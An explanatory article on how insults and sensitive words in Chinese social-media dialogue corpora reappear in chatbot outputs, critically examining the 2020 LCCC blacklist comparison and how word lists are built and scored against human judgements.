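# Offensive and sensitive wording in chatbot training dialogues: how it reappears in outputs and how word lists measure it

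## How a chatbot learns its wording from other people's replies

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Since the mid-2010s, developers have built many chatbots on language models, programs that learn from large collections of human writing to estimate which word is likely to come next in a text. Collections of social media replies include insults, obscenities and words that platforms ban, so a chatbot trained on them can write such words too. Carry-over occurs when kinds of wording found in a model's training data reappear in its outputs.

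One common way to measure offensive and sensitive wording is with a blacklist (word list) of words and symbols. A program flags every text that contains at least one listed item and counts each occurrence as a hit. Using such a list, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset* that a model trained on an older corpus of Chinese replies wrote about five times as many blacklisted words as a model trained on their own cleaned corpus. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know where the replies come from and how training uses them.

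### Posts and replies

A post-and-reply pair is a short public message together with one comment that another user wrote under it. *A Dataset for Research on Short-Text Conversation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) gives a typical example from Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter. A user writes that they are on a balcony in Hawaii at sunset with a big glass of wine. The post received seven different replies, all of them suitable. One commenter wants to see photos. Another tells the user to stop showing off, because everyone else is still coding in the lab. A third asks when the talk will be, which makes sense only to someone who knows that the trip was for a conference.

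Developers turned to such pairs because they are plentiful, while real conversations are expensive to collect. In 2013 Weibo had over 500 million registered users, who wrote more than 100 million messages a day. In *Pchatbot*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2021) gathered 341 million pairs from one year of Weibo. By their count, PERSONA-CHAT, a well-known set of conversations between paid participants, has 10,981 dialogues.

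The practice began with Twitter. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated replying as translating a post into a reply, and found it harder than translating between languages because so many replies can be right. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, trained a neural network on Twitter conversations. Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, trained one on 4.4 million Chinese post-reply pairs from Weibo, with about 20 replies to each post. These pairs make up the Short-Text Conversation (STC) corpus, the older corpus in the 2020 comparison.

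Reddit supplied longer exchanges. Users there reply to replies, so comments branch like a tree. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treated every path from the first post to a last comment as one dialogue, which produced 147 million dialogues. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) used 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Wang, Ke and colleagues applied the tree method to Weibo, collected 79 million raw dialogues, and cut them down to the Large-scale Cleaned Chinese Conversation corpus (LCCC). Its base version has 6.8 million dialogues. The large version has 12 million and also draws on other public collections.

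People did not write these comments to train a chatbot, and some are poor examples for it to learn from. Some replies answer an earlier comment instead of the post. Others are spam, or contain hashtags, links, emoticons and the "Reply @nickname:" that Weibo inserts automatically. Some replies don't fit the post at all. In one pair that Wang and colleagues printed in 2020, a user admits to having nearly used face wash as toothpaste, and the reply is that green is this year's fashionable colour. Developers have long removed some of this material. For STC, Shang and colleagues dropped trivial replies such as "wow", filtered out likely advertisements, and kept only the first 30 replies to a post, but none of these steps is aimed at insults or obscenities.

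### Raising the probability of the next word

A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word. (A retrieval chatbot picks a ready-made reply from a stock, and has only the wording that the stock contains.) At each step the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. Call the conversation so far *S*, made up of the words *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, and the human reply *T*, made up of the words *x*ₘ₊₁ to *x*_N. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of the whole reply as a product:

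$$p(T\mid S)=\prod_{n=m+1}^{N}p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

In one example post from Shang and colleagues, someone is eating a fish sandwich. If the model gives "sounds" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of the reply, "yummy" 0.05 after that, and the end of the reply 0.5 after that, the reply "sounds yummy" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025.

Training goes through the pairs and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the words people actually wrote more probable. Developers do this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log *p*(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁) over all the words of all the human replies. The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. It doesn't depend on whether a word is offensive, so an obscenity in a human reply counts exactly as much as "yummy".

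A toy case shows what follows. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pairs whose posts are so alike that they amount to one context, and 20 of the 1,000 replies contain an insult. Let *q* be the total probability that the model gives to replies with an insult. The part of the loss that depends on *q* is

$$-20\ln q-980\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest where 20/*q* = 980/(1 − *q*), that is, at *q* = 0.02. Per reply, this part of the loss comes to 0.098 at that point. A politer model with *q* = 0.001 would score 0.139 and a ruder one with *q* = 0.1 would score 0.149, so training pushes both back towards 2%. A model that ruled out insults altogether would have an infinite loss, because 20 of the replies it had to account for would be impossible.

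Two papers give reasons to expect real models to behave like this, within limits. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sorts possible answers into classes, which here would be "insult" and "no insult". Its theory predicts that the probabilities of the classes will match the data if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among them, and if the questions resemble those in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more simply that if a model gave its more probable answers too much weight as a group, scaling them all down by one factor would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. The paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training. Those measurements cover only exam answers, and insults in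 open conversation are a less clearly defined class, so the 2% is best treated as the value that training pushes a model towards.

### Listed words in places where nobody wrote them

In Shang and colleagues' design, one part of the network turns the post into a long row of numbers, and another part writes the reply from those numbers rather than looking it up in a table of replies for each post. Similar posts tend to get similar numbers, and so similar replies. If people in the corpus swear at referees, the model may swear at a referee whose name never came up in training. The last step of the calculation gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero, however small, in every context.

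Roller and colleagues point out that generative models also tend to copy from the current conversation, so a rude user can provoke a rude reply even from a model trained on filtered data. For Microsoft's DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues removed every dialogue whose reply matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases, and left out whole Reddit forums. The model still produced occasional toxic outputs, so they withheld the code that generates replies.

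A Chinese chatbot that writes in characters rather than whole words can also produce an offensive word that never appears in its training dialogues. Shang and colleagues gave their model the 40,000 most frequent words in replies and replaced every other word with a single placeholder, so the model could not write a word outside that vocabulary. The 2020 models of Wang and colleagues instead use a vocabulary of 13,088 Chinese characters, and most Chinese words are combinations of characters. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 毛片, a pornographic film, which combines the harmless characters 毛 ("wool") and 片 ("film"). If a cleaning program deletes every dialogue containing 毛片, the two characters still appear in words such as 毛衣 (sweater) and 照片 (photograph), and the model can still put one after the other.

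The chatbot may even have learned the combination from other text. The 2020 team trained its dialogue models on Chinese novels, including comedies, romances and mysteries, before training them on Weibo replies. The novels contained about half a billion units of text, so the models can still produce a word that is common in novels but absent from the dialogues. A listed word in a chatbot's output therefore does not prove that the dialogue corpus contained it. Attributing the word to the corpus requires comparing models that had the same earlier training.

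Web-scale training text is still not clean. Newer models write in tokens, chunks of text that a program builds by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, so a long token is a sign of a frequent phrase. The 2025 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o and classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as "polluted". Of these, 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. The label is broad (it covers "watch online"), and the finding concerns the text from which the vocabulary came, not how often GPT-4o writes these phrases. When asked to repeat a polluted token, GPT-4o succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for ordinary tokens.

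### From probabilities to a reply

A trained chatbot assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a decoding procedure uses them to choose the words of a reply. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search extends several unfinished replies at each step and keeps the ones with the highest overall probability; Shang, Lu and Li kept ten. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding the least probable words.

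The choice of decoding method strongly affects how often rare wording appears. In the toy case, plain sampling would produce an insult in about one reply out of 50. If each draw is independent, a conversation with 50 such replies has about a 64% chance of containing at least one insult. Greedy search on the same model might never produce one, because some harmless word is likely to be more probable at each step. Wang and colleagues generated the sample conversations in their 2020 paper with top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. They used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less lopsided before the draw. A count of listed words therefore depends on both the model and the decoding method.

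The 2% figure also applies to a particular stage of a model's training. A base model is a language model after its first training on large text collections. Post-training now means the later training or adjustment that makes the model follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. The 2020 paper instead uses "post-trained" for models that have had further next-word training on dialogues. This training makes a model's wording more like that of the dialogues, by the same arithmetic as before.

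Much of today's post-training uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score from a person or a program. The model is then no longer trained to match human replies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, though its theory does not exclude it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that post-trained models may not be calibrated. If a base model has an insult rate of 2%, the finished chatbot's rate may be far lower, which is what the developers want. The simple link between corpus and output holds best for base models and for the dialogue models of roughly 2015 to 2021.

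### Dirty, sensitive, offensive, noisy

Discussions of "cleaning" a corpus conflate several things that a word list alone cannot separate. A dirty word is a swear word, an obscenity or an insult. The example in the 2020 paper is 小婊砸, a joking respelling of "little bitch", in a complaint about someone whose behaviour has left the writer full of negative energy.

In Chinese practice, a sensitive word is one tied to a regulated subject such as politics, pornography, drugs or violence, whether or not it is used rudely. Usage varies, however, and Qian and colleagues count abuse among the sensitive words, so their category overlaps with dirty words. The word 毒品 ("drugs") is clearly sensitive but not dirty. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) quote two uses of it in *COLD*, a collection of Chinese comments labelled by human readers. One commenter uses it when warning a friend against buying marijuana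 because China polices drugs strictly, and another uses it to sneer at how women earn the money for drugs.

Only the second of those comments is offensive text, meaning text that human readers judge to insult, threaten or demean a person or group. Whether a text is offensive depends on the whole text and on what its writer is doing with it. For example, one comment in the collection opens with an obscene exclamation and then calls a black man awesome. The readers labelled it inoffensive, but Baidu's commercial text filter flagged it.

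Conversely, a reply can be offensive without containing any word from a list. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is cruel as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?" Offensive messages without listed words are common. When the same team asked paid participants to write offensive messages, with no filter to get past, only 18.2% of the messages contained an item from a list of common English obscenities.

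Noise, the widest category, covers whatever a developer does not want a chatbot to imitate. Most of it is inoffensive, such as emoji, advertisements, user names and leftover platform tags. Qian and colleagues cut links, hashtags and emoticons out of a message and kept the rest, but discarded the entire message-reply pair if it contained a sensitive word. Wang and colleagues instead used blacklists that combine dirty and sensitive words with dialect, personal names, special symbols, emoji and advertising words, and a single match removes the dialogue. One listed word is levofloxacin, an antibiotic, and the example given for it is a user suggesting that someone might try some.

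## The 2020 Weibo comparison and what it reported

Wang and colleagues released LCCC and a family of chatbots trained on it in August 2020, because Chinese had few large dialogue collections. Measuring offensive wording was not their aim, and their figures on blacklisted words take up only three sentences among the corpus statistics. The team made the word list to clean LCCC, so judging the figures requires some knowledge of how they built the corpus.

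### Who the conversations came from

The team first hand-picked Weibo accounts run by professional news media and noted which users commented on their news. They treated these commenters as "high-quality" seed users, reasoning that automated accounts seldom follow daily news. They then collected the seed users' own posts and the replies to them, which yielded the 79 million raw conversations.

Choosing users this way guards against bots, but it may do little to reduce rudeness. The team gives no evidence that people who comment on news stories swear less than other Weibo users, and anyone could have written the replies under their posts.

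LCCC-base comes entirely from these conversations. GitHub's *CDial-GPT*, a surviving copy of an early version of the project page, lists what the team added for LCCC-large, including 2.74 million exchanges from subtitles, 2.32 million from the forum Tieba and 0.4 million from the gossip board of PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board.

### Rules, a blacklist and two classifiers

Several of the cleaning rules, which later Chinese dialogue models also used, repaired dialogues. They deleted web addresses and "Reply to @" tags, split conversations of more than 30 turns into shorter ones, and kept one copy of any word or phrase repeated more than six times in a sentence. Other rules discarded the whole dialogue if a reply was too long, too short or bland, looked like an advertisement, or merely repeated the post. A reply counted as bland if 90% of its three-word sequences were very common.

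The blacklist has five classes. One combines dirty words, sensitive words and dialect, so the class closest to offensive language also catches ordinary regional speech. Another covers special topics, including the antibiotic levofloxacin. The others are names, forms of address and unknown abbreviations; special symbols and emoji; and platform signs, such as words that accompany advertisements, pictures and videos. To illustrate platform signs, Wang and colleagues print an inoffensive message from a student with an arts-stream score of 574 who asks where to apply, preferably for a teacher-training course in English. The message ends with the name of the messaging app WeChat in brackets.

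In the Chinese announcement of the corpus (汉语堂, *1200 万对话数据开放！清华 CoAI 课题组开源大规模对话数据和中文对话与训练模型*, 2020), the team adds that they spent several weeks checking dialogues by hand to improve the rules. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports a test of the blacklist itself, such as a check of how many flagged dialogues a human reader would find offensive.

Rules and lists cannot detect that a reply makes no sense, so the team also trained two classifiers, programs that learn from human-labelled examples how to sort texts. Both use BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to such tasks. The team trained the first on 100,000 labelled conversations. A conversation counted as noisy if it had any of the faults already described, or if its reply was garbled, incomplete, irrelevant or tied to a passing event, or mentioned a festival, place, time or gender absent from the post. The team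 trained the second on 10,000 utterances to identify conversations that make sense only with something outside the text, such as a picture.

The first classifier was correct on 73.76% of test examples and the second on 77.60%. The team does not report how many of the errors were clean dialogues thrown away and how many were noisy ones kept. They set each classifier's cut-off by comparing F-scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most of the noisy dialogues (recall) and most of what it flags is noisy (precision). For LCCC-large they loosened the cut-off. Neither classifier targets insults specifically. The first may catch some that the blacklist misses, but its training examples give insults and serious typos the same label.

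### How much survived

Cleaning removed most of the raw material, as the team's totals show:

| Version | Dialogues | Raw | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCCC-base | single-turn | 52.7 million | 3.35 million | 6.4% |
| LCCC-base | multi-turn | 26.7 million | 3.47 million | 13.0% |
| LCCC-large | single-turn | 63.3 million | 7.27 million | 11.5% |
| LCCC-large | multi-turn | 28.2 million | 4.73 million | 16.8% |

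LCCC-base kept 8.6% of the Weibo conversations. It kept multi-turn dialogues at twice the rate of single exchanges, even though a longer dialogue has more places for a listed word to appear. Perhaps the rules against bland, very short or advertising replies removed a larger share of single exchanges. The team does not report how many dialogues each step removed, so the low share kept does not show how much of Weibo is rude.

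The team states in a disclaimer on the project's GitHub page that it does not guarantee the cleaning caught all inappropriate content.

### Sixty per cent, and "five times more"

To estimate how noisy the older STC corpus was, the team ran their blacklist over it and found that 60% of its conversations contained "dirty words, sensitive words, special symbols, etc." They also reported that the model trained on STC "generates five times more blacklist words than that trained on LCCC". Strictly, "five times more" means six times as many, but writers usually mean five times as many, which is also the more cautious reading.

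The 60% is the share of dialogues that were flagged, not a rate of offensiveness, because a harmless emoji, a personal name or the word "WeChat" flags a conversation just as an obscenity does. Of every 60 flagged conversations, 10 might contain a swear word and 50 only an emoji or a name, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues give no breakdown by class that would distinguish the two cases.

The flagged share also depends on the unit counted. An STC conversation is one post with one reply, and a listed item in either flags the pair. If posts and replies were equally likely to contain a listed item, independently of each other, a flagged share of 37% among utterances would produce 60% among pairs, since 1 − 0.63² ≈ 0.60. STC also has about 20 replies for each of its 219,905 posts, so one emoji in a post flags about 20 conversations. A chatbot trained on STC learns to write the replies, but the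 team gives no separate figure for replies.

A similar flagged share in the raw LCCC material would also not explain why so little of it survived. If the blacklist had flagged 60% of those conversations too, 40% would have remained, and the other rules and the classifiers would have had to remove almost four-fifths of those to leave 8.6% of the raw total.

### What the paper leaves out

Wang and colleagues do not name the two models behind the fivefold figure, and several of their models fit the description. The STC model could be any of three. Two were trained only on STC: a 113-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and a 73-million-parameter network of an older type. The third was trained on Chinese novels and then on STC. The LCCC model could also be any of three, all trained first on novels and then on LCCC-base (two models) or LCCC-large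 (one model).

These models were all small. The paper gives the size of those trained on novels as 104 million parameters, the project page gives 95.5 million, and the model card for one of them, thu-coai's *CDial GPT LCCC large*, gives 98.6 million. Google's chatbot Meena, from the same year, had 2.6 billion.

Before the quality tests in the paper, the team fine-tuned every LCCC model, training it further on STC for up to ten passes. It is also unclear whether they counted blacklisted words before or after this step. If they counted after it, both models in the comparison had learned from STC, and the fivefold gap is the difference that remained. If they counted before it, the comparison is the simple one that their sentence suggests.

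The number of outputs and the absolute rates are missing too. Five times as many could mean 500 hits against 100 in 1,000 replies, or 5 against 1. With only six hits in all, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 22% of the time if each hit were equally likely to come from either model. The team also does not mention adjusting for length, although longer replies have more room for listed words. Nor do they describe the prompts, which matter because a rude post can draw a rude reply.

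The decoding settings could matter as much as the data. For the top-p sampling in the quality tests, the project page on GitHub gives a threshold of 0.9 alongside the temperature of 0.7. The project's script for generating replies, lemon's *infer.py* (2020), has different defaults: a temperature of 1 and no top-p threshold. Suppose a model has to choose between a harmless word with a probability of 98% and an insult with a probability of 2%. At a temperature of 1, it writes the insult 2% of the time. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, so the insult's share becomes

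$$\frac{0.02^{1/0.7}}{0.02^{1/0.7}+0.98^{1/0.7}}\approx 0.004$$

This is a fivefold drop with no change to the model. A top-p threshold of 0.9 would then remove the insult, because the harmless word alone has a probability above 90%. Using the same settings for both models would make the comparison fairer, but the ratio between them could still vary with the settings.

The comparison also doesn't break down hits by class, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in rudeness. If the STC model wrote 90 emoji and names and 10 dirty words in 1,000 replies, and the LCCC model wrote 10 emoji and names and 10 dirty words, the totals would be 100 and 20, a ratio of five to one, even though the two models swore equally often.

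Finally, the team does not print the blacklist. The corpus is available, with 12,007,759 dialogues in the large version according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for LCCC*. Anyone can run another list over it, but that would be a new measurement and could not confirm the old one. SourcePulse's *clean-dialog* describes a later cleaning program from the account that hosted the project's early code. Its users can take blacklists from public collections such as funNLP. This is only a faint clue to the kind of list used in 2020, because it is unknown whether the team did the same.

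### One list for cleaning and for scoring

The team removed blacklisted words from LCCC and then counted blacklisted words in the outputs. A model trained to predict the next word should write those words less often after training on the cleaned dialogues, and the fivefold figure is consistent with this. The count does not show whether the model also became less offensive, because any insult missing from the list was neither removed from the dialogues nor counted in the outputs.

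Respellings such as 小婊砸 show how this could happen. If the list contained this form but not some newer variant, dialogues with the variant would have stayed in LCCC, and the model could have learned it without getting a worse score. A fairer test would score both models with a second list that was not used in the cleaning, or have human readers judge the outputs.

The human evaluation in the paper does not fill this gap. Three judges rated 200 replies from each of five models. A reply earned one point if it was grammatical, logical and relevant, and two if it was also informative, so a fluent, detailed insult could get full marks. In one printed example, a model trained on LCCC-large and then on STC answers a post about someone called Anthony whose hands are too small to sink a shot. It replies that this kid is brilliant and that it really wants to punch him. The reply is probably praise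 and contains no obscenity, so only a reader who knows the conversation could judge it.

The LCCC model still wrote a fifth as many listed words as the STC model, even though the LCCC dialogues should have contained none. Some may have come from the novels, and others may have appeared when the model joined harmless characters into a listed word. If the team counted after fine-tuning on STC, that corpus is the most obvious source.

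### Other differences between the two models

The most closely matched pair among the team's models would be the one trained on novels and then STC and the one trained on novels and then LCCC-base, before any fine-tuning on STC. They have the same size and starting point, but the second was trained on far more reply examples. STC supplied about 4.4 million replies for up to 30 passes, or roughly 130 million training examples. In LCCC-base, every utterance after the first in a dialogue serves as a reply, which gives about 13 million replies, or roughly 400 million examples over 30 passes. Any other pairing would be less even. The plain Transformer, for instance, was not trained on the novels.

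The two corpora also differ in ways unrelated to cleaning. STC is at least five years older and contains only single exchanges, whereas about half of the dialogues in LCCC-base have several turns. The team also gathered LCCC through its own set of seed users. If the people in STC used more emoji or mentioned more names, a model trained on their replies would score worse on this blacklist even if nobody had cleaned LCCC.

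The team could have made a better comparison by training one model on a sample of the 79 million raw conversations and another on an equally large sample of the cleaned ones. The period, platform and choice of users would then have been the same for both models, but the team reports no such experiment.

### Nine dirty words in 1,000 samples

The early project page, as preserved on GitHub, gives the only absolute count of dirty words in outputs. The team randomly selected 1,000 generated samples and found 23 cases of repetition, 9 of dirty words and 2 of other faults. The team titled the table "Toxic Generation Statistics", although most of the faults in it are repetition. Neither the paper nor the Chinese announcement includes the count.

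Nine dirty words in 1,000 samples is a rate of 0.9%, but the team does not name the model that produced the samples. The table belongs to an evaluation of models fine-tuned on STC, so the samples probably came from one or more of those. The LCCC-large model is one candidate, because examples from it appear directly below the table. The team may instead have reused the replies from the human evaluation, since five models with 200 replies each also make 1,000. In that case the nine dirty words would be spread over five models, only two of which had trained on LCCC.

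The count therefore doesn't give the missing rate for either model in the fivefold comparison, but it does suggest that dirty words were rare in the outputs of such models. If the fivefold gap held for dirty words alone, a rate of 0.9% of replies for the LCCC model would put the STC model at 4.5%, while a rate of 0.9% for the STC model would put the LCCC model at about 0.2%.

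## Building a word list and testing it against human judgement

Nobody outside the 2020 team can check the blacklist behind the fivefold figure, so anyone repeating the measurement has to build a new list. This involves choosing categories, gathering words, matching them against text, and comparing the flags with human readers' judgements.

### Categories first, then words

A single total over mixed categories is hard to interpret, as the 2020 count of emoji, names and obscenities showed. A study of rude chatbots needs a separate category for dirty words. Sensitive words need several categories, because the name of a drug and the name of a politician have little in common. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes five categories from Chinese laws and regulations: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illicit advertisements. It adds a sixth for text that breaks no rule,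 and scores detectors on each category separately. Only "abuse" comes close to what human readers consider offensive, and a chatbot that keeps recommending betting sites has a different fault from one that insults people.

Counting each category separately requires rules for overlaps. A reply that contains both an obscenity and a drug name counts in two categories but only once in the total of flagged replies, so the category shares can add up to more than the overall share. Entries can also overlap. If a list contains both 强奸 ("rape") and 强奸犯 ("rapist"), one use of the longer word produces two hits unless the program keeps only the longest match. Researchers can count one hit or two, as long as they state their choice and apply it to every corpus and model they compare.

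Most of the words can come from published lists. Qian and colleagues filtered their Weibo corpus with a sensitive-word list from funNLP, a public collection on GitHub. Deng and colleagues used 14,000 sensitive words from another GitHub project. Narrower lists cover insults. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (Xiao, Bouamor and Zaghouani, 2024) describes SexHateLex, a large lexicon of abusive and gender-related terms that accompanies a collection of Weibo posts about sexism. ToxiCN, a set of labelled comments from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the forum Tieba, also has a lexicon.

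These lists serve different purposes, so it helps to record why each entry is there. Liu and colleagues' annotators kept such a record for written rules. When a text belonged to a category but matched no existing rule, they added or revised a rule, and when it did not belong, they discarded the text. The maker of a word list could similarly store, next to each entry, one text it should catch and one it should not.

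### Matching in a language without spaces

A program can find most word boundaries in English text by looking for spaces. Chinese text normally has no spaces, and *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (2018) points out that nothing else clearly marks where one word ends and the next begins. A program that checks Chinese text against a word list can either ignore word boundaries or guess them.

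Substring search ignores word boundaries and looks for the listed characters anywhere in the text. It never misses a listed word in its listed spelling, but it also matches the same characters when they belong to other words. For example, 24口交换机, a network switch with 24 ports, consists of 24口 ("24-port") and 交换机 ("switch"). The end of the first word and the start of the second together spell 口交 ("oral sex"), so a substring search would flag an advertisement for the switch. Single-character entries are even riskier. Xiao, Bouamor and Zaghouani mention 干, which is an obscene verb in some contexts but means "do" or "work" in others, as in 干活 ("to do work").

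The alternative is word segmentation, in which a program first divides the text into words and then compares whole words with the list. If it divides the network switch into 24口 and 交换机, the false hit disappears, and so does the one in 干活 if the program keeps that as one word. But segmentation can't distinguish between two meanings of the same word. The correct division of 这活我来干 ("I'll do this job") is 这 / 活 / 我 / 来 / 干, and the last word still matches the listed character, although its meaning here is harmless.

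Segmentation can also make a word list miss offensive words. If the insult 小婊砸 isn't in a program's vocabulary, the program may split it into three separate characters, none of which is on the list. Unfamiliar words are a general problem for these programs. Qian and colleagues added a dictionary of legal terms to Jieba, a general-purpose segmentation tool, before using it on posts from legal forums. They applied their sensitive-word list before segmenting the text, which suggests that they searched for substrings.

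One remedy is to add the whole blacklist to the segmenter's dictionary, but the segmenter may then wrongly identify listed words in harmless text. Another is to run both substring and whole-word matching and read the texts where they disagree. If an entry has 500 substring hits and 40 whole-word hits, either it is appearing inside other words or the segmenter is splitting it, and a few examples will usually show which.

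Some expressions stay ambiguous however the program matches them. According to Xiao and colleagues, 咸家富贵 means "may your whole family die" in Cantonese-speaking areas but "may your whole family get rich" in a Mandarin context.

### Recall, specificity and precision

To test a list, researchers draw a sample of texts and have people label each one as offensive or inoffensive without seeing the flags. Every text then falls into one of four groups, depending on its label and on whether the list flagged it. Three rates follow from the counts:

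$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{offensive and flagged}}{\text{all offensive}}$$

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{inoffensive and unflagged}}{\text{all inoffensive}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{offensive and flagged}}{\text{all flagged}}$$

Deng and colleagues ran such a test on COLD, their collection of comments from Weibo and Zhihu. Three native speakers labelled each of the 5,323 comments in its test set. By majority vote, 2,107 were offensive and 3,216 were not. Agreement on whether a comment was offensive reached 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for such a subjective question, so the labels are a reasonable standard.

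For their list of 14,000 sensitive words, Deng and colleagues report a recall of 63%, a specificity of 48% and a precision of 44%, which correspond to roughly these numbers of comments:

| Readers' label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 1,330 | 780 | 2,107 |
| Inoffensive | 1,670 | 1,540 | 3,216 |

The word list matched the readers' labels on 54% of the comments. Random labels matched on 50%, and a classifier that the team had trained on other COLD comments matched on 81%. Accuracy can mislead, though. A program that flagged nothing would have been right about all 3,216 inoffensive comments and scored 60%, higher than the word list, while missing every offensive comment.

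A flag was weak evidence that a comment was offensive. The list flagged 63% of the offensive comments but also 52% of the inoffensive ones. Offensive comments made up 40% of all the comments and 44% of the flagged ones.

### Why 14,000 words did so badly on COLD

The list's low precision comes from words that people use both to insult and to discuss. "Drugs" (毒品) appears in the friendly warning about marijuana mentioned earlier, and also in a comment that asks what black people have brought to China, "drugs or rape". "Rape" (强奸) appears in one comment observing that marital rape is hard to establish, and in another objecting that people assume all victims are women. It also appears in a comment that the readers judged offensive, about the claim that children who attend kindergarten in China can expect to be raped. Deng and colleagues counted the listed words across the test set and found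 that most occurred in both offensive and inoffensive comments. Some strongly offensive words were frequent in comments that argued against prejudice, because people who object to a slur often repeat it.

The hostile question about drugs and rape also shows how abbreviations lower recall. Its writer spelled out "drugs" but shortened "rape" to two Latin letters. A list that has just the ordinary spellings would catch the comment only because of "drugs", and would have missed it if the writer had mentioned rape alone.

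Many offensive comments in COLD contain no listed word. Of the 2,107 offensive comments, 1,819 attack a group rather than an individual, and such attacks often use ordinary words. In one example from the team's instructions to annotators, the writer claims to oppose racism but to loathe black people. The comment contains no obscenity, and a list that included "black people" to catch it would also flag thousands of harmless comments.

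That difficulty comes partly from how the team collected the comments. Offensive comments were sparse on the two platforms, so they searched for discussions of race, gender and region, with search terms that included both slurs and ordinary words such as "Henan", "girlfriend" and "Chinese people". They then picked test comments from across the range of an early classifier's scores. As a result, the inoffensive comments in COLD tend to discuss the same sensitive subjects as the offensive ones, which makes the two hard to separate with a word list. In everyday chat about dinner or football, far fewer harmless messages would contain a sensitive word, so specificity would probably be higher. Length also matters, because shorter messages leave less room for accidental hits. COLD comments average 49 characters, whereas replies in one of Qian and colleagues' Weibo sets average about ten words.

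Precision, however, could be much lower outside COLD because it depends on how common offensive text is. If only 2% of comments were offensive and the list kept its recall of 63% and specificity of 48%, its precision would fall to 2.4%. The 44% precision therefore can't be assumed to hold for another corpus.

The list was also a poor fit for the task because it collects sensitive words, whereas the readers were asked about offence. "Drugs" belongs on a list meant to find talk of drugs, but a comment can mention drugs without being offensive. The test shows that a large general list of sensitive words is bad at detecting offensive comments about race, gender and region, but not how a shorter list of swear words would perform on chatbot replies. Deng and colleagues also do not break down the results by type of word.

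### Disguised spellings and new slang

An exact match fails if even one character changes. People who expect a filter often replace characters with others that sound or look similar, shorten words to initials or use emoji, and their readers usually understand. Some of these spellings become ordinary words. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, give the example of 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), which sounds much like 垃圾 ("rubbish") and which they describe as more common on social media than the original. Maintainers can add such a spelling to a list once it is well known, but the new entry will also flag messages about the food.

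Slang is a different problem because it may not come from an older word already on the list. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied posts by players of otome games, romance games made mainly for women. They used a language model to identify toxic expressions in the Weibo posts, and 39.9% of the distinct expressions used slang, abbreviations, substituted characters or emoji. Slang and memes made up 26.5%, substituted characters 5.0% and emoji 1.8%. These figures count each expression once, however often it was used, and exclude toxic posts the model missed. They suggest that, in this community at least, keeping up with new vocabulary would improve a list's recall more than tracking altered characters.

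Measurements of how much disguised wording reduces detection performance are mostly available for language models and classifiers, not word lists. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced words in 4,582 labelled sentences with similar-sounding words or emoji. They scored detectors with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results. The score for GPT-4o, prompted in Chinese, fell from 0.80 on the original sentences to 0.73 with sound-alikes and 0.75 with emoji. The score for COLD's classifier fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with sound-alikes and 0.62 with emoji.

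Xiao and colleagues also report that a word list's macro F1 fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on the sentences with sound-alikes. A steep fall is expected, since changing the listed words removes the hits, but the two numbers can't be right as described. Every offensive sentence in the original set contained a word from the same list, so the list must have caught all of them. Even if it had also flagged every inoffensive sentence, its macro F1 would have been 0.33, the same score it would get if it flagged nothing after the change. The test set also can't measure how many offensive sentences the list would miss in plain spelling, because its offensive sentences were chosen using the list's own words.

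*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with more kinds of alteration. The researchers altered about 2,500 toxic sentences in eight ways, kept the versions that human readers could still follow, and asked nine language models to judge them. With instructions in Chinese, the recall of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 92% on the plain sentences to an average of 70% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 83% to 60%, and Qwen-turbo, the most robust, fell from 91% to 86%.

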